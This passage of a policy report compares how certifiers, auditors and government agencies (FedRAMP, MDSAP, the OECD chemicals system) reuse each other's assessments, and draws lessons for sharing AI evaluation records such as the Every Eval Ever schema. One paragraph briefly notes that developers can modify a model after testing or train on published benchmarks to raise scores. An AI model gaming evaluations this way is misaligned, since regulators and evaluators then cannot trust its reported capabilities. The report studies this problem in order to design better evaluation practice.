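2. It satisfies itself that whoever produced them met the relevant standard, which for testing is ISO/IEC 17025, and any further requirements of the certification scheme.
3. It assigns someone who took no part in the evaluation to review all the information and results.
4. It has someone who took no part in the evaluation make the decision, and it keeps authority over that decision.

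A certifier that uses another organisation's test result adopts it as its own, so it can't defend a bad certificate by pointing out that the other organisation ran the test.

When a manufacturer buys its own tests and inspections and sends the results to a certifier, the certifier can use them without signing a contract with the laboratory or the inspection body, according to European Accreditation's *Question 37.19 ISO/IEC 17065 cl. 6.2.2.3 Legally binding contracts* (2019). The certifier must still confirm that their work met all applicable requirements. A certifier can also obtain accreditation without doing any testing of its own. European Accreditation's *Question 37.10 Certification agreement and decision* (2019) counts checking an incoming report against the scheme's requirements as an evaluation activity in itself.

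Clause 7.4.5 lets a certifier use all or part of an earlier evaluation, but it applies only to schemes that make evaluation the certifier's responsibility. *Product Certification Accreditation Program*, by the US accreditation body ANAB, notes that in some schemes the evaluation takes place before the application and is not part of the certifier's work. Every scheme still requires a review, and the reviewer needs full information about the evaluation and its results. ANAB concludes that a certifier that has only an existing certificate cannot carry out this review.

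ANAB also does not let certifiers accept a supplier's own declaration in place of evidence when the standard for a certificate requires the product to meet a second standard. Unless the scheme provides otherwise, the certifier must review evidence, such as test reports, that the product fully complies with the second standard. ANAB argues that users would mistake an accepted declaration for certification.

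A certifier of AI products would face similar problems with a developer's system card. If the card said only that an outside firm found the model acceptable, the certifier would still need the firm's method, settings and results for its review, and some reason to believe that the firm was competent. The standard requires the tester to meet ISO/IEC 17025, but not necessarily to be accredited. If the evaluator were unaccredited, the certifier itself would have to examine the evaluator's staff, methods and impartiality, which could cost more than the test.

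How much to retest depends mainly on the scheme. Scheme writers may get more guidance on this, since a 2025 ISO draft lists prior conformity assessment results among the things a scheme should cover. If a certifier finds that a product fails a requirement and the client wants to continue, the certifier must explain what further evaluation it needs to confirm that the client has corrected the problem.

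### National differences in the CB scheme

The CB scheme helps manufacturers sell the same electrical product in several countries. It belongs to IECEE, the conformity assessment system of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for electrical equipment. A manufacturer first applies to a national certification body in one country. A laboratory in the scheme tests the product against an IEC standard, and the certification body issues a CB test certificate to go with the test report. The manufacturer then submits both to a certification body in the country where it wants to sell, with a supplement on that country's national differences, if any.

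National differences are requirements that depart from the IEC standard. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, explains that member countries must declare them and send them to the IECEE secretariat for publication. A manufacturer can therefore look up each market's differences in advance and ask the first certification body to have the product tested for them too. The second body can accept the common part of the report and concentrate on whatever the first test left out.

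Members trust these reports because experts from other member bodies and laboratories audit applicants on site. According to TÜV Rheinland, the scheme has 52 member bodies and about 276 testing laboratories. IECEE's *Taking conformity assessment further* (2019) also attributes mutual recognition to the confidence that peer assessment creates. It presents the scheme as a direct way into world markets where authorities, retailers and buyers accept the certificate and report, so access still depends on their acceptance.

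The scheme also allows tests at a customer's own facility, in four stages that differ in how much the recognised laboratory does. According to IECEE's *Frequently asked questions*, the laboratory's staff or a qualified local representative carry out all the tests at the first stage. At the second, they watch every part of each test programme. At the third, they watch selected parts of each programme, and at the fourth, selected parts of only some programmes. AI evaluators also often work on equipment the developer controls. A record could use similar grades to show whether the evaluator ran the test, watched all of it or watched only a sample, instead of calling all three "third-party testing".

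AI regulators have no equivalent list of national differences. If they agreed on a common test, each could declare what it wanted to add, such as prompts in its national languages or questions about local law. A foreign regulator could use Christoph's proposed summary for model reports to see what an evaluator had tested, but the evaluator would also need to know what that regulator required beyond the common test.

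### Auditors' reports on service organisations

Financial auditors often depend on work by someone they did not hire. When a company pays another firm to run its payroll, an error at that firm could make the company's accounts wrong, but the company's auditor may have no practical way to inspect the firm. The payroll firm, known as a service organisation, hires its own auditor, the service auditor, to examine its controls (the procedures and technical measures that prevent or detect errors) and write a report that all its customers can use.

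ISAE 3402 is the international standard for such reports when the controls matter to customers' financial reporting. Its Hong Kong counterpart, HKICPA's *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2020), states that these reports can provide appropriate evidence for the customers' auditors. The corresponding US report is called SOC 1. A SOC 2 report instead covers security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, according to AICPA's *Illustrative Management Assertion and Service Auditor's Report for a Type 2 Examination*.

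A service organisation may have both a SOC 1 and a SOC 2 report. Open Exam Prep's *22.3 Service Organizations, SOC Reports, and CUECs*, a study guide for accountants, explains that a SOC 2 report does not replace SOC 1 evidence in an audit of financial statements. A company that uses a cloud provider could have an excellent SOC 2 report on the provider's data security and still lack evidence that the provider calculates its invoices correctly.

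Before relying on a report, the customer's auditor has several things to check:

- Scope. The report has to cover the services, systems and transactions the customer actually uses.
- Period. A Type 1 report describes the design and implementation of controls at one point in time, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a stated period. If the customer's financial year ends in December and the report ends in September, the auditor has no evidence from it about the last three months.
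- Exceptions. The service auditor lists tests in which a control failed, and the customer's auditor must judge whether the failure matters for this customer.
- Subcontractors. A report may leave out the controls of a firm on which the service organisation itself depends, such as a data centre.
- Customer controls. Some of the service organisation's controls work only if the customer does its part.

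Controls that a service provider relies on its customer to carry out are called complementary user entity controls. A payroll firm, for example, may restrict access to named employees of the customer but rely on the customer to report when one of them leaves. If the customer does not, a former employee can still log in even though the payroll firm's own controls worked as its auditor described. The customer's auditor therefore has to test the customer's controls.

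Accounting firm UHY's guidance *Evaluating a SOC 1® from Your Service Organization* (2026) advises companies to fill any gaps in the report with additional controls, procedures or evidence. The report is only one source of evidence for the audit. PCAOB's *AS 2601*, the US auditing standard on the subject, covers the report alongside the auditor's own work to understand the customer's controls, assess the risks and check the accounts directly.

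Auditors have not always done this properly. The Center for Audit Quality (2017) listed problems that US inspectors had found in audits of securities brokers and dealers. Some auditors had obtained the service auditor's report without evaluating it or considering whether it gave them enough evidence. Others had not tested the customer controls that the report specified. These mistakes were in how auditors used the reports, so better reports would not have prevented them.

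Something similar could happen with an AI evaluation. A developer may test a model with a content filter, a limit on requests and staff who review suspicious accounts. A company that builds a product on the model might remove the filter or have nobody to review accounts. The original score would still be accurate for the system the developer tested, but the company could not rely on it for its product. A list of the safeguards a result depends on, and who must maintain each one, would help a second institution recognize when it cannot rely on that result.

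### Reusing a component's security evaluation

Computer security evaluators have the most detailed rules for reuse. Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, covers products with several layers from different companies. The usual example is a smartcard, where one company makes the chip and another writes the software that runs on it. Evaluators may already have tested the chip when the software company applies for a certificate for the whole card.

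The process, called composite evaluation, goes roughly as follows:

1. The chip's evaluator writes a full technical report and extracts from it a shorter report for reuse. The certification body that oversees the chip's evaluation has to accept the shorter report.
2. The software developer receives the chip's security guidance and designs the software to follow it.
3. The card's evaluator checks that the card contains the evaluated version of the chip, that the security claims for chip and card fit together, and that the software follows the guidance.
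4. The evaluator tests the complete card and tries to break into it, using the chip's results to plan the work.
5. The card's certification body confirms that the chip's report is still valid and relevant, and issues its own report if the card passes.

The reuse report has to identify the chip, its developer, its evaluators and its certification body, and give the assurance level and the verdict. It describes the chip's design and the configuration the evaluators tested, and explains how to verify the settings that affect security. It also lists the attacks they considered, the tests they ran and the results, in enough detail for the card's evaluator to reproduce attacks that the software must help to resist. The developer's guidance has to cover any remaining weakness the software must work around.

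Even with all this information, new tests are still needed. Common Criteria lets evaluators reuse results for the components but requires additional testing and vulnerability analysis of the whole product. A card with a secure chip can still be insecure if the software fails to turn on one of the chip's protections.

Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024), which sets supplementary rules for certification bodies, also limits use of the reuse report to 18 months. The card's evaluator must submit the results of its own attack tests within that time. If several layers build on one another, the limit applies to the oldest reuse report in the chain. The card's certification body can demand an earlier reassessment of the chip if attack methods have changed significantly, so even an unaltered chip may need new tests. The EU's cybersecurity certification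 scheme has its own guidance on the procedure, ENISA's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2025).

The supplementary rules specify who may see each document. The reuse report goes to the card's evaluator and certification body, but not to the software developer or the sponsor of the card's evaluation. All four receive the chip's public certification report. The chip's developer controls the transfer of the reuse report, so it can block reuse by refusing to release it. Recipients get marked copies by a secure route. AI evaluators need similar protections for records that contain successful attacks or dangerous biological questions.

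Composite evaluation works best when the layers are clearly separate. In Common Criteria, it assumes that the upper layer uses the lower one without modifying it. A company that puts its own instructions and interface around an unchanged language model comes fairly close to this. If the company fine-tunes the model, it changes the lower layer, and the original evaluators' results may no longer apply. Common Criteria also describes embedded components, which can influence the rest of the product in unintended ways, but it has no specific technique for combining evaluation results in that case.

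### Which of these practices AI testing has

In all four fields, recipients accept another organisation's measurements more readily than its conclusions. They check the tester's competence and whether the test covers their case, and they remain responsible for their own decisions. Recipients differ in how much they retest. An authority may not retest at all if an accredited laboratory used the right method, while a smartcard evaluator always tests the finished card.

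AI testing has some of the documents these practices require but few of the institutions and common rules behind them.

| Practice | In established fields | In AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the item | Serial numbers, versions and configuration lists | Record formats have fields for the model and settings, but a hosted model may change under the same name |
| Using an agreed method | Published standards, with national differences declared in the CB scheme | Many benchmarks, whose scores can depend on the software and settings |
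| Confirming competence | Accreditation for particular tests, or a check by the certifier | Mainly reputation, contracts or government status |
| Listing the user's duties | Customer controls and security guidance | Developers describe safeguards, but have no common rule for linking each result to the safeguards it assumes |
| Limiting age | A stated period, or 18 months for smartcard reuse | No common limit, although developers may change a model within weeks |
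| Sharing sensitive details | Restricted reports for evaluators and certifiers | The STREAM standard recommends disclosure to an independent third party |

Some gaps would be fairly easy to close. Without waiting for a new law or standard, an evaluator could use its next report to list the safeguards it assumed and label any information it took from the developer. Signed digital records could later help recipients check who issued a report and what it covers. Agreeing on methods will take longer, since evaluators first have to show that a test measures something regulators care about.

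That last problem limits how much AI testing can borrow from laboratory practice. Accreditation would show that a laboratory can run a benchmark properly, but the recipient would still have to judge whether the benchmark suits its own question.

### Accreditation for AI testing in 2026

Accreditation bodies have begun to work on AI, but the accreditations they announced in 2026 cover neighbouring fields or activities other than testing AI models. In June 2026, a Polish laboratory called the ICT/AI Testing and Experimentation Facility received accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, but not for testing AI models. According to NASK's *The ICT/AI Testing and Experimentation Facility Has Obtained PCA Accreditation* (2026), the accreditation covers a cybersecurity standard for internet-connected consumer devices.

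ANAB (2026) accredited the NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab in June under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, and described it as ANAB's first accredited inspection programme for the safety of physical AI systems, such as robots. The lab inspects systems from companies that build with NVIDIA's Halos products, and its inspections serve as a basis for later certification. A second institution would therefore want to know how the lab keeps its inspections independent of NVIDIA's interest in those products. Accreditation as an inspection body also differs from accreditation to run laboratory tests.

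Biometrics is the nearest example of accredited testing. Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU* reports that France's accreditation body accredited a laboratory for evaluations of biometrics, digital identity and cybersecurity. Reports from such a laboratory could help a notified body assess a face-recognition system, but they would not cover whether a general-purpose model can help someone make a weapon.

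Certification of AI management systems has advanced further. The UK pilot for bodies that certify these systems has led to a first accreditation. UKAS accredited BSI, the British standards and certification organisation, which can now issue accredited certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for these systems. UKAS's *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment* (2026) concerns assessors' own use of AI and adds no accreditation requirements.

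None of these bodies has accreditation to test general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities or for the strength of their safeguards. A laboratory elsewhere may have it, but could be easy to miss because each accreditation body keeps its own directory and does not issue a press release for every new scope. A regulator that receives an evaluation of a frontier model therefore cannot expect it to come from an accredited laboratory, and for now will usually have to judge the evaluator's competence itself.

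## How public agencies use each other's assessments

Governments also share assessments. US agencies use one another's security reviews of cloud services, medical device regulators share audits and product reviews, and countries in an OECD system accept each other's chemical safety tests. In each case the agency receiving the assessment makes its own decision, but the legal pressure on it to use the other agency's work varies widely. These arrangements have run for years, so there is some evidence of how much reuse they produce.

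### The FedRAMP security package

Before a US agency uses a commercial cloud service, an agency official must accept the security risk in a document called an authorisation to operate. In 2011 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) so that agencies would not each have to assess the same service from scratch. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the programme and describes it as a "do once, use many times" framework, according to *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

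The shared record is an authorisation package, which traditionally has four parts:

- The system security plan sets out the service's security requirements and the controls that the provider has in place or plans to add.
- The security assessment plan describes how an independent assessor will test those controls.
- The security assessment report gives the assessor's results.
- The plan of action and milestones lists the risks the assessor found and how the provider will deal with them.

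An AI evaluation record corresponds roughly to the assessment report. A second agency can also use the rest of the package to learn what the provider claims, what the assessor planned to test and which known weaknesses remain.

When GAO did its review, a provider could apply to a board of chief information officers from three departments or find an agency to sponsor it. The sponsored route worked as follows:

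1. The provider finds an agency that wants the service and will sponsor it.
2. An independent assessor writes a test plan with the agency's input, tests the service and reports the results.
3. The agency reviews the package, has the provider and assessor deal with any problems, and issues its authorisation.
4. The FedRAMP office reviews the assessor's plan and report, and lists the service as authorised.
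5. Another agency that wants the service reads the same package and issues an authorisation of its own.

### The presumption of adequacy

FedRAMP was based on OMB policy until December 2022, when Congress wrote it into law. The U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies* requires an agency to check whether a FedRAMP authorisation exists before starting its own. If so, the agency must use the existing assessment "to the extent practicable". The law also presumes that the assessment is adequate for the agency's own authorisation.

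The agency still has to make its own authorisation decision and remains responsible for its own information security. Its head may find "a demonstrable need" for requirements beyond those in the package. If the agency considers the package wholly or substantially deficient, it must document its reasons in the package it produces from its own work. It also sends GSA a copy of each authorisation letter it issues based on a FedRAMP authorisation.

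Agencies' reuse of FedRAMP packages is reliance as medical regulators define it, except that the law makes it the default. The recipient of a foreign laboratory's report relies on it only if persuaded, whereas a US agency needs a reason to set a FedRAMP package aside. Since June 2026, FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) has made refusal harder by barring an agency from demanding extra material from a certified provider unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. Staff may still ask for clarification.

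Congress provided for the section's repeal five years after enactment, so the presumption will lapse on 23 December 2027 unless Congress extends it.

### How often agencies reuse packages

By April 2023, 300 cloud services had FedRAMP authorisation, and GAO counted 1,478 uses of these authorisations by the 24 major federal agencies. The count includes both sponsorship and reuse. If each service had at most one sponsor among these agencies, at least 1,178 of the uses, or about four in five, were by agencies reusing a package that someone else had reviewed first. This is a rough inference, and it doesn't show how much of each package the later agency checked again.

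The presumption of adequacy can't explain much of this reuse, because it had been law for only four months. Reuse had grown faster earlier, from 390 uses in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019. It then took almost four more years to add a similar number. OMB's requirement that agencies use FedRAMP, and their growing need for cloud services, are more likely causes. Not every agency complied with the requirement, and nine told OMB that they were using unauthorised services in the last quarter of 2022. Officials at the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs said that some services met specific needs and others were already in use before FedRAMP existed.

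The savings from reuse are unknown. Most agencies' estimates of the cost of sponsoring a service fell between $69,000 and $400,000, but agencies calculated them in different ways, and the Department of Labor did not track its costs. Providers' estimates ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million. Multiplying the sponsor's cost by the number of later users would overstate the savings, because each later user still has to read the package and reach a decision. OMB lacked consistent figures even for sponsorship, and GAO warned that OMB could not tell whether its efforts to reduce costs were working.

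The first assessment was a bottleneck. Four providers reported difficulty finding a sponsor, and GAO heard that agencies wanted to use the services but did not want to pay for the extra staff or contractors. An agency that waits for another to go first can reuse the assessment package without that expense, but if every agency waits, no package is produced.

Two years later, officials from 15 of 24 agencies still reported trouble finding services with a FedRAMP authorisation, according to GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026). Eleven of the 15 agencies had failed to buy a service or faced long delays because the vendor could not or would not go through the authorisation process. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had to restart one purchase after its vendor gave up its authorisation as too expensive to maintain.

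Small Business Administration officials also found it hard to tell which of a major cloud provider's products were authorised, because an authorisation may cover only some of them. The presumption of adequacy is of little help to a buyer who can't tell whether the package covers the product. FedRAMP's new data-sharing rules will require providers to describe the services their authorisation includes.

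### Machine-readable packages and FedRAMP 20x

Packages under FedRAMP's older Rev5 process can run to hundreds or thousands of pages, according to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026). NIST developed the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) to make this kind of material machine-readable. OSCAL has separate but linked file structures for security plans, assessment plans, results and outstanding weaknesses, so a program can trace a failed test to the control it concerns or compare this year's results with last year's. An official still has to judge whether a failure matters to the agency.

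FedRAMP 20x, which began in March 2025, changes both the content and the format of the package. Providers show how their security practices meet a set of "key security indicators" instead of working through a long list of controls, and one aim is to check at least 80% of the requirements automatically. Providers can also apply to FedRAMP without a sponsor, which removes the bottleneck that GAO found. In the first pilot, providers moved from yearly assessments to online "trust centers" that show their security status almost in real time. A later agency would then read a current record rather than a months-old report.

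FedRAMP finalised its Consolidated Rules in June 2026, and they become mandatory on 1 January 2027. Under these rules, providers are expected to update their packages whenever something changes, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services*. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* describes an emphasis on sharing data in human-readable form and in JSON, a common format for structured data. FedRAMP will take no new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027 and plans to end existing Rev5 authorisations by the end of 2028.

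The result in late 2026 is a mixture of formats. A short structured overview replaces the base security plan for Rev5 services, and Schellman's *Navigating CMMC and FedRAMP Together* notes that it must exist in both human-readable and JSON versions. For most Rev5 packages, FedRAMP planned to require only some machine-readable data and leave most of the content in semi-structured text. OSCAL files can be written in JSON, but not every JSON file follows OSCAL, so two agencies may still need a common template before their software can exchange the contents.

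FedRAMP has started issuing certifications, its new name for authorisations, under its new rules. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that the AI search company Perplexity was the first to receive one in Class C, which is close to the old "moderate" level. Seven services had the new entry-level Class A certification. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Government were among the products with pilot certifications from before the new rules, and nearly 100 more products had begun the process.

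The average review time at FedRAMP's central office also fell from a year to under 30 days after the office moved most of its staff to final assessments, its director told Federal News Network (*FedRAMP putting final pieces in place for major modernization effort*, 2026). That figure covers only the office's own approval, and agencies must still be able to use the package afterwards. In May 2026, most agencies had not yet reviewed a 20x package. Nicole Thompson, GSA's FedRAMP security director, told an industry event that many of the officials who authorise services did not know how to evaluate one. The programme set up support groups and visits to agencies in response.

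Some agencies have had a strong reason to learn to use 20x packages, because three AI services came through 20x only and had no Rev5 package. In November FedRAMP said that products with pilot certifications were already widely used across government, but admitted that it lacked the data to show this. So there is no good measure yet of whether machine-readable packages increase reuse.

### One audit for several medical device regulators

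No government stands above the world's medical device regulators, so nobody can order them to presume that a foreign assessment is adequate. The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) creates confidence by having regulators supervise the auditors together. It works in roughly these steps, according to IMDRF:

1. The participating regulators agree on the programme's policies and requirements.
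2. They decide together which auditing organisations to recognise, and assess each of them every year.
3. A recognised organisation audits a manufacturer once, against the relevant requirements of all the participating regulators.
4. Each regulator uses the audit report under its own law.

Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), regulators set the questions before the audit, so the report covers what each of them needs, though they can use it differently. Canada requires an MDSAP certificate for most devices above the lowest risk class. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the reports in place of its routine inspections, but still inspects a factory if it suspects a problem.

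Affiliate members do not take part in the joint supervision, but they may rely on the reports, the certificates or both to meet their own requirements. Each decides how much to rely on them. An affiliate knows that several other regulators check the auditors every year, whereas a recipient of an AI evaluation usually has no such assurance about the evaluator.

Before committing to the idea, the founding regulators ran a pilot from 2014 to 2016 to find out whether one audit could meet the needs of several jurisdictions. The 2017 final report concluded that it could, and identified weaknesses and changes to make. IMDRF presents the pilot as a proof of concept but gives no figure for inspections avoided or money saved.

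An MDSAP audit examines the manufacturer's quality management system and does not replace the review of a particular device. In AI, the nearest counterpart is certification of a developer's management system.

### Singapore's abridged review

Singapore's Health Sciences Authority (HSA) offers an abridged review route for medical devices that have already passed review by one of its recognised reference regulators. The version sold in Singapore must have essentially the same intended use as the version the other regulator approved. The manufacturer submits proof of that approval and summarised technical documents. HSA may ask for more information before it makes its own decision.

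The condition on intended use limits what the earlier approval can support. Suppose another regulator approved a scanner to help specialists confirm a diagnosis. If the manufacturer wanted to sell the same scanner in Singapore for screening healthy people, the evidence of accuracy might not apply to that use.

Brazil applies a stricter test of sameness in its abridged route. The device must be "essentially identical" to the approved one in its technical specifications, intended use, manufacturer, manufacturing process, and safety and performance study results. The foreign approval document must also identify the device, its manufacturer, its intended use and its instructions.

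APACMed's *From Concept To Practice*, a report on a December 2025 workshop in Bangkok, describes how Singapore's Health Sciences Authority (HSA) came to rely on other regulators' assessments. HSA first made limited use of assessments from a few established regulators, and its reviewers still examined selected parts themselves. As they gained experience, HSA reduced the depth of its reviews and moved staff to monitoring devices already on sale. Thailand similarly began with pilots for a few products, then extended reliance to whole classes. It later made an arrangement with Singapore that also covers monitoring after approval, so HSA is now an authority that others rely on.

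### Accepting chemical test data

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a stronger arrangement for chemicals, called Mutual Acceptance of Data. A 1981 decision of its Council requires members to accept safety tests from other member countries if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice. India, Singapore and South Africa are among the non-members that have since joined.

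The test guidelines specify the method, such as how to measure whether a substance is toxic to fish. Good laboratory practice covers how the laboratory plans, performs, records and archives the study, so that an inspector can reconstruct what happened. Each country has a monitoring authority that inspects its laboratories and audits individual studies. A company can therefore have a new pesticide tested in one country and submit the same study in many others, where regulators are not allowed to demand a repeat just because the work took place abroad.

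Each regulator draws its own conclusions from the data. It estimates how much of the pesticide will reach people, rivers and wildlife under local conditions, then applies its own standard of acceptable risk. Two countries can accept the same fish study and reach opposite decisions, perhaps because farmers in one of them spray close to rivers.

Mutual Acceptance of Data is an intermediate case between reuse and recognition. Governments have a binding duty to accept the test data, but not any conclusion drawn from it. The arrangement depends on an international agreement, so it isn't an example of reuse without law. But it shows that governments can use each other's test data without first agreeing on how much risk to tolerate.

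The OECD estimated in 2019 that its work on chemicals saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year. It added up the cost of the tests that companies would have repeated and the work that governments would have duplicated if countries had acted separately, then subtracted the cost of running the programme. The total includes savings from shared work on pesticide reviews as well as from Mutual Acceptance of Data. It also depends on an assumption about how many tests countries would have required without the system, which nobody can observe directly. The estimate is good evidence that the savings are large, but the exact figure is less certain.

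### Why regulators hesitate to rely on each other

Regulators with no binding duty to use foreign work can decline it even when it is sound, and many do. The Bangkok workshop brought together regulators from Asia, Australia and the Middle East, the WHO and several manufacturers to discuss why. APACMed represents the device industry, which gains from faster approvals, and its report on the workshop is not a consensus position of the regulators. The report is better evidence of what worries officials than that reliance works.

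Participants worried most about trust. They saw a regulator's lack of openness about how it reviews products and controls risks as a bigger barrier than scientific or technical disagreement. Regulators find it hard to defend a decision based on another authority's work if they don't know what that authority checked. IMDRF advises regulators to compare the other authority's system with their own in detail and, if necessary, to observe that authority's work or join its assessments.

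Such a comparison can show that a partner has made no assessment to rely on. In one of IMDRF's examples, a regulator finds that its partner exempts low-risk devices from registration, so it relies on the partner only for moderate- and high-risk devices, which the partner does assess. An AI regulator could likewise be wrong to treat a model's presence on a foreign market as a sign that somebody had evaluated it.

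Officials also feared that reviewers would lose their skills if they stopped doing full reviews. HSA had encountered this concern among its own staff, and reviewing selected parts allowed them to learn from foreign assessments. IMDRF suggests that an authority could keep doing the work it knows well and rely on others where it is short of staff. Alternatively, it could build expertise in new areas and gradually come to rely on others in familiar ones. The first approach is easier to start, but the authority then relies most on others where it is least able to notice their mistakes.

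Some governments worried about giving up sovereignty. IMDRF replies that no outside body should impose a reliance programme, and that a regulator should keep the power to change or end it. Australia's regulator told the workshop that it had sometimes relied on overseas certification but still approved a narrower use, or required the manufacturer to collect data on the device for years afterwards. The workshop report doesn't give the number of such cases.

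The remaining obstacle was that few programmes could show results. Participants criticised "vanity metrics", such as the number of agreements signed, and preferred to measure time saved for patients and staff hours moved to riskier products. IMDRF also recommends performance indicators, and adds that regulators should track where and why their decisions differ from those of the authority they rely on. Neither document reports such figures for an existing programme.

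Workshop participants found that reliance was least developed for changes after approval. A device that is initially the same in two countries may diverge as the manufacturer updates it at different times. Participants proposed asking whether a difference changes the basis for the first regulator's decision. If it does, the relying authority needs to assess the difference itself. To apply this test, the authority has to hear about changes promptly and know the reasons for the original decision, so a certificate alone is not enough.

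### What seems to make reuse happen

The arrangements differ most in what the second body has to accept.

| Arrangement | What obliges the second body to use the record | What it may still do | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | A statutory presumption, plus OMB policy | Add requirements for a demonstrable need, or refuse to authorise | 1,478 uses of 300 authorisations by April 2023, savings unknown |
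| Single audit programme | Each participating regulator's own law or policy | Inspect the factory itself, review the device | A pilot that regulators judged successful |
| Singapore's abridged review | Nothing beyond HSA's own rules | Ask for more information, refuse registration | HSA's account of staff moved to other work |
| Mutual Acceptance of Data | A binding OECD decision | Assess the risk and ban the chemical | An estimate of over €309 million a year for the wider programme |

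None of these programmes had a comparison group, so it's impossible to tell how much each feature contributed. Agreeing on the method before testing is probably the most important feature. FedRAMP has baseline requirements, the single audit programme has common audit criteria, and chemical laboratories have the OECD guidelines. Singapore has no common test, so it has to limit its route to regulators it already knows and still do a shorter review of its own.

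Shared supervision of testers also helps, because the second body does not have to investigate each one. But it does not guarantee that testers work uniformly. Two cloud providers complained to GAO that FedRAMP's independent assessors interpreted the same requirements differently.

The second body also needs access to the full record. The U.S. Code requires GSA to provide a secure way to store and share packages "to enable better reuse" across agencies. Without one, each agency would have to request the package from the provider or the sponsor, and either might refuse or take months to reply.

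Someone must also have a reason to pay for the first assessment. A chemical company pays for tests because it can't sell its product without them, and it can then use the same study to enter several markets. FedRAMP's sponsors paid for work that mostly benefited other agencies, so the shortage of sponsors was predictable. A voluntary evaluation of an AI model may have the same problem if it mainly benefits institutions that did not commission it.

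A legal default in favor of reuse probably matters less for starting reuse than for keeping it going. FedRAMP packages were in wide use before Congress created the presumption, and Singapore's route never had one. But a default protects officials who accept a package in good faith, because they can point to the law, and it means that anyone who wants to repeat the work has to explain why.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

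FedRAMP's AI certifications are the easiest to misread because they cover the security of the cloud service, not the model's behaviour. An agency that buys ChatGPT through FedRAMP can reuse the evidence on matters such as how the provider controls access and protects data. The certification doesn't cover whether the model gives wrong answers on benefits claims or helps a user make a weapon. A package on the model's behaviour would need its own requirements and assessors.

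FedRAMP also operates within a single government. Congress can require the Department of Agriculture to presume that an assessment made for the Treasury is adequate, but it has no such authority over foreign regulators. The programme is therefore a reasonable model for sharing AI evaluations among one government's departments, but a poor one for sharing them between countries.

The chemicals system crosses borders, but it tests something much more stable than an AI model. A pure substance will be as toxic to fish next year as it is now, and publishing the test method does not change how the substance behaves. An AI developer, however, can alter a model after the test or train it on a published benchmark, deliberately or by accident, which can raise the score without improving the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. An AI version of Mutual Acceptance of Data would therefore need some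 tests that developers could not see in advance, and regulators would have to accept results from questions they might not be allowed to see either.

Singapore's condition on intended use is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because people use the same model to write letters, advise patients and run software. It is easier to apply to a finished product, such as a chatbot for booking hospital appointments. Two regulators could agree that the chatbot has the same intended use in both countries, and then check whether differences in language, patients or safeguards affect the earlier result.

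## What surveys of published AI evaluation records found

FedRAMP could move towards machine-readable packages because agencies already agreed on what a package should contain. Published AI evaluation results have no such common form. They appear in research papers, developers' reports, leaderboards (public rankings of models) and software logs, and each source gives different details. In 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from universities, companies and other organisations, released two projects that bring these results together. Every Eval Ever gives them a common file format, and Evaluation Cards adds context and shows what is missing. Researchers also used the collected data to count the gaps.

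### The five blocks of an Every Eval Ever record

Every Eval Ever began in February 2026. It consists of a schema, which is a fixed list of fields and the kinds of entry each can hold, and a public collection of results that follow it. Each record is a file in JSON and describes one evaluation run on one model. Batzner and colleagues divide the contents into five blocks:

- Source covers who produced the result, how they are related to the developer, and whether the contributor ran the test or copied the result from a paper or leaderboard.
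- Model gives the developer, the model's name and how the evaluators reached it. They may have used a company's hosted service or run the model on their own computers, and the same model can give different answers in each case.
- Configuration lists settings such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, and the maximum length of an answer.
- Results holds each score with its scale, any estimate of uncertainty, and whether a higher score is better.
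- Instance data is an optional second file with the individual prompts, answers and marks. For an AI agent, it can include every use of a software tool.

The results block prevents some mistakes that readers could make if they saw only a metric's name. Perplexity, for example, measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Its formula is e^(L/N), where L is the model's total error and N is the length of the text. Some software measures length in tokens (words or fragments of words), and some in whole words. Batzner and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 2 7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, both calculated from the same total error. A reader who saw both figures labeled only "perplexity" might think they came from two models of different quality.

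A second institution would often find the instance data the most useful part, because it could mark the individual answers by its own rule or keep only the questions relevant to its decision.

### Converters, partial records and corrections

Evaluators are unlikely to retype old results into a new format, so the project provides programs that convert logs from three widely used testing tools: HELM, lm-eval-harness and UK AISI's Inspect AI. Volunteers have added converters for public leaderboards. A validator then checks that the required fields are present and contain the right types of data. By 4 May 2026, the collection held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

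A converter can't recover details that the original log left out, and it sometimes relies on assumptions. For example, if an lm-eval-harness log has no numeric score for an answer, the converter enters zero and marks the answer as wrong. A reader who saw only the converted score would mistake a missing score for a wrong answer.

Batzner and colleagues accepted partial records because a stricter rule would have excluded many existing results. A record must identify the source, the testing software, the model and the results, and give its own creation date. The settings and the test date are optional. A valid record created in September 2026 could therefore describe a test from 2024. If a contributor doesn't know a setting, the field stays empty instead of receiving a default value.

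Many fields are left empty. When each of the 31 source formats counts equally, records give the model's name 100% of the time on average, the hosting platform 27% of the time, and the temperature and maximum answer length 23% of the time each. When each result counts equally, the hosting platform is missing or unknown in 98% of cases. Coverage looks much worse by this measure because a few large sources dominate the collection. About 71% of the runs came from alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers.

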